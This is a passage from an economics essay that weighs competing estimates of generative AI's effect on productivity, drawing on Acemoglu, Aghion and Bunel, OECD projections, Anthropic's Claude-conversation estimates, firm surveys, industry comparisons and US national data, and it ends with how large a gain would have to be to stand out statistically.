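The last result is 19 times the first, so people who disagree about AI's national effect mostly disagree about how much work it reaches and how much it saves on that work, and hardly at all about the theory.

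### A more optimistic reading of the same studies

Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is 0.68 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, ten times Acemoglu's. They had good reason to raise the 23% share, because Svanberg and colleagues had calculated that it would reach about 50% in ten years if computing costs fell 22% a year, and about 80% if they halved every year.

Aghion and Bunel's other changes are weaker. Their 60% for exposure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who judged exposure by the abilities jobs require instead of by lists of tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% is not a share of output, but assume the two are similar. Their labour saving of 40% is the average of 25% for support workers after a few months, 40% for writers, and 55.8% for developers who built a simple web server in a trial. At firms whose developers adopted agents, finished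 work rose by 12% at most. Replacing the 40% with 14%, and changing nothing else, cuts their ten-year gain from 6.8% to 2.4%.

They also tried a separate method that needs no workplace studies. If AI does for productivity what electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it does what computers did in the US around 2000, the rise would be 0.8 points. These estimates hold only if AI turns out to be that kind of technology, and the computer surge was largely confined to the US.

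Economists writing for the OECD also accounted for the speed of adoption and the mix of industries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) projected 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year in countries such as the US and the UK, which specialise in finance and IT, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimated up to 0.9 points of total factor productivity growth for the US, based on an analysis of 65 industries. The projected gains were largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work, so even the optimistic projections show builders gaining less than software companies.

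### Estimates from Claude's own conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses 100,000 conversations from the Claude website instead of the handful of workplace studies. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken with and without its help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken a person about 90 minutes, and Claude shortened it by about 80%. Applying these savings to the same tasks throughout the economy gave 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years, enough to double the growth rate since 2019.

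Labour productivity growth includes the effect of the extra equipment firms buy, so it isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's figure. If labour receives about 60% of national income and firms add equipment in step with their output, 1.8 points of labour productivity growth corresponds to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity growth, still about 16 times Acemoglu's 0.07.

The proxy problem is especially clear here because the data consist entirely of tasks that people chose to give to AI. A lawyer may ask Claude to summarise a clean, typed lease but summarise a handwritten one from 1974 herself. Both count as the same task in the official list of lawyers' tasks, so the 80% saving on the typed lease is applied to both.

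The estimated savings also leave out work done outside the chat, and Anthropic warned that this probably made them somewhat too high. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80%, but it falls to 47% if the user then spends half an hour checking the result.

The theorem is also less reliable for savings this large. Suppose 5% of a firm's working hours go to a task that AI lets it do in 80% less time. If the firm keeps the same mix of work, it saves 4% of its hours and produces about 4% more per hour. The standard calculation, which uses logarithms, gives 8% because it assumes that the firm will do much more of the faster task and that the extra work is worth having. That can be true of market research but not of preparing annual accounts, since a firm needs only one set.

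Appel and colleagues revised the estimate in January 2026 to address two of these weaknesses. They multiplied each task's saving by Claude's success rate on it to account for unreliable output. To account for bottlenecks, they assumed that the tasks AI does not speed up limit the gains from those it does, as classroom time limits how much a teacher gains from faster lesson planning. They also added a sample of requests that companies' own software sends directly to Claude.

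| Extra labour productivity growth (points a year) | Claude website | Business traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| If workers can instead shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The allowance for failures is probably too small. If Claude succeeds at the 90-minute task two-thirds of the time, multiplying the 72 minutes saved by two-thirds gives 48 minutes. But after a failure the user has lost 18 minutes and still has 90 minutes of work to do, so the average saving is 42 minutes. Appel and colleagues defend their method by arguing that people may use Claude only for the parts of a task it can do. Claude also judged its own success, and users tend not to bring it tasks they expect it to fail.

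The new baseline of 1.8 matches the old one because Appel and colleagues chose a cut-off to reproduce it, so the match is not independent confirmation. They needed a cut-off because a sample of a million conversations, up from 100,000, contains many more rare tasks. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. They call that increase mechanical and are right to distrust it, but it shows how much the estimate depends on treating a few conversations as evidence about a whole occupation.

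The conversations predate Claude Opus 4.5, whose release was followed by a jump in developers' output. Success rates have presumably risen since, which would raise all of these figures.

### What ordinary firms say

In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most firms were already using AI, but about nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity. If AI were already raising productivity by a point or more a year, many managers should have noticed.

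The survey results are compatible with large gains at the leaders. If one firm in ten had gained 10% over three years and the rest nothing, the average gain would be 1%, and nine in ten executives would correctly report no effect. The survey therefore can't disprove the studies of heavy adopters, but it shows that their results were not yet typical.

The executives forecast a 1.4% gain over the next three years, or just under half a point a year. The American executives expected 2.25%, or about three-quarters of a point a year, which is well above Acemoglu's forecast and close to what Appel and colleagues get after allowing for both failures and bottlenecks. The executives also predicted a fall in employment equal to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, while American employees asked the same question expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

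Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs about 2025 and 2026. Most respondents came from a survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. For both years, the finance chiefs reported larger gains than their own revenue and headcount figures implied.

| Average gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
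| Implied by revenue and headcount | 0.6% | 1.8% |

By the implied measure, at least three-quarters of the firms had no gain in 2025, while the top tenth gained 3% or more. Firms that had invested in AI gained more than average, between 0.8% and 1.5% depending on the sector. The median firm expected to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026.

The reported gain for 2025 equals the implied gain for 2026, and Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the money arrives a year after the improvement. That is possible, since a firm that answers customers faster might keep more of them at next year's renewal. But the 1.8% for 2026 is a forecast by the same people who made the higher estimate for 2025, so the match mostly shows that their answers are consistent.

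Official data now allow a rough check of that forecast. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the expected gain for 2026 was 1.9%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If the finance chiefs were right, AI produced nearly all of that growth, and everything else that normally raises productivity added 0.2 percentage points. It is much more likely that they were too optimistic, or that some of the revenue they credited to AI came from competitors, who would not have reported the loss as an effect of AI.

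### Industries that use more AI

If AI raises productivity, productivity growth should have picked up most in the sectors that use it most. Chad Syverson, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, tested this for the US in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. He compared each sector's AI adoption in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25.

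Contributions rose more in sectors that used more AI, but the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, which uses little AI but sped up a lot. Without retail the association more than doubles, though Syverson concedes that dropping an awkward sector is poor statistical practice. The period also starts three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused a good part of the measured change.

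Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a clearer pattern when they compared growth in output per worker across industries in 29 European countries, after accounting for overall growth in each country and industry. Where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 to 5 points more in total between 2022 and 2024. The same test found no link in 2015–19, before generative AI, which suggests that these industries were not already growing faster. In the US, where they measured use by workers, productivity grew 2.9 points more, relative to its earlier trend, in industries with 10 points more use between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025.

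The American figure is too large to be the effect of AI alone. If ten more people use AI in an industry of 100 workers than in another of the same size, each of those ten would have to produce 29% more for AI to explain a 2.9% difference in output. Yet the American users in Bick and colleagues' own survey said that AI saved them 6.1% of their working hours. And if the roughly 40% of Americans who used AI at work had each become 29% more productive, AI alone would have raised national productivity by nearly 12% in under three years. Productivity grew about 6% from all causes in that time.

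So most of the American gap between industries must come from other things that go with AI use, such as better software or better managers. In Danish data, adoption likewise accounted for only about a quarter of the decline in jobs in exposed industries. Bick and colleagues say their estimates are not causal. Their check for the years before AI was also less reassuring for employment, because in its main version the European industries that later used more AI had already been adding jobs faster in 2015–19. In the later years, they found no clear link between AI use and employment in Europe or the US.

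Workers' time savings are a safer guide to the size of the effect, and they give a smaller number. In the US, 37.1% of workers had used AI in the previous week, and those workers saved an average of 6.1% of their hours, or 2.3% of all working hours. Spread over the roughly three years since ChatGPT came out, that would add about 0.7 points a year to productivity if workers converted every saved hour into finished work. The studies of software teams suggest that they convert far fewer. The savings are also self-reported, and the developers in METR's study believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

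### National figures

By Syverson's calculation, US labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had passed. Ten years at the higher rate would leave income per person 7% higher than ten years at the lower rate.

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the productivity acceleration, which began before ChatGPT was released and while spending on AI was still small. The acceleration also coincided with a burst of job changes and new businesses after the pandemic. Syverson concludes that AI probably did not start the acceleration but could be contributing by now. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects older causes. They expect the eventual effect, however, to be large and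 long-lasting.

US productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than the average since 2022, even though businesses were using AI agents much more. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the official annualized growth rate for that quarter, which was 3.6% overall and only 0.3% in manufacturing. The actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%. Productivity rose 1.2% over the previous three quarters combined, which is about 1.6% annualized.

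### How large an effect would have to be

A real gain at a few firms can easily be too small to detect in totals like these. Extending the gains measured in customer support and software to every American in those jobs would add only about 0.4% to national output. Spread over four years, that is about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, and productivity growth often changes by a full point from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

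How much AI would have to add before the change stood out depends on how long economists have been watching. Suppose yearly growth typically strays from its average by v points, and economists compare n years with AI to m years without it. By the usual statistical standard, the extra growth has to exceed roughly

2 × v × √(1/n + 1/m)

The table below assumes that v is 1 point, a reasonable figure for the US, and that the comparison period is ten years. Its last two columns give the extra growth heavy adopters would need if they produced 5% or 20% of national output and no other firm gained or lost anything.

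| Years with AI | Extra national growth needed (points a year) | Needed at heavy adopters with 5% of output | Needed at heavy adopters with 20% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 31 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 18 | 4.5 |

For a clear national effect, firms with 5% of the economy would have to grow 24 points a year faster because of AI. No study has found gains that large, so the absence of such an effect is no reason to doubt the smaller gains that economists have measured. The leaders' gains would have to be even larger to offset losses at rivals, or while firms are still building up the unmeasured investments behind the J-curve. National figures also barely capture better service at the same price, and higher quality was among the benefits that finance chiefs reported most.

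By this standard, 1.8 points of extra growth a year would stand out within two years of starting. At 1.2 points, the estimate from Claude conversations after allowing for failures, it would take about four years, and at 1.0 about seven. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would never stand out, because a ten-year comparison period is too short to estimate normal growth that precisely. The pickup since 2022, whatever its cause, has been 0.7 points a year for about four years, which is less than the 1.2 needed to stand out over that time.
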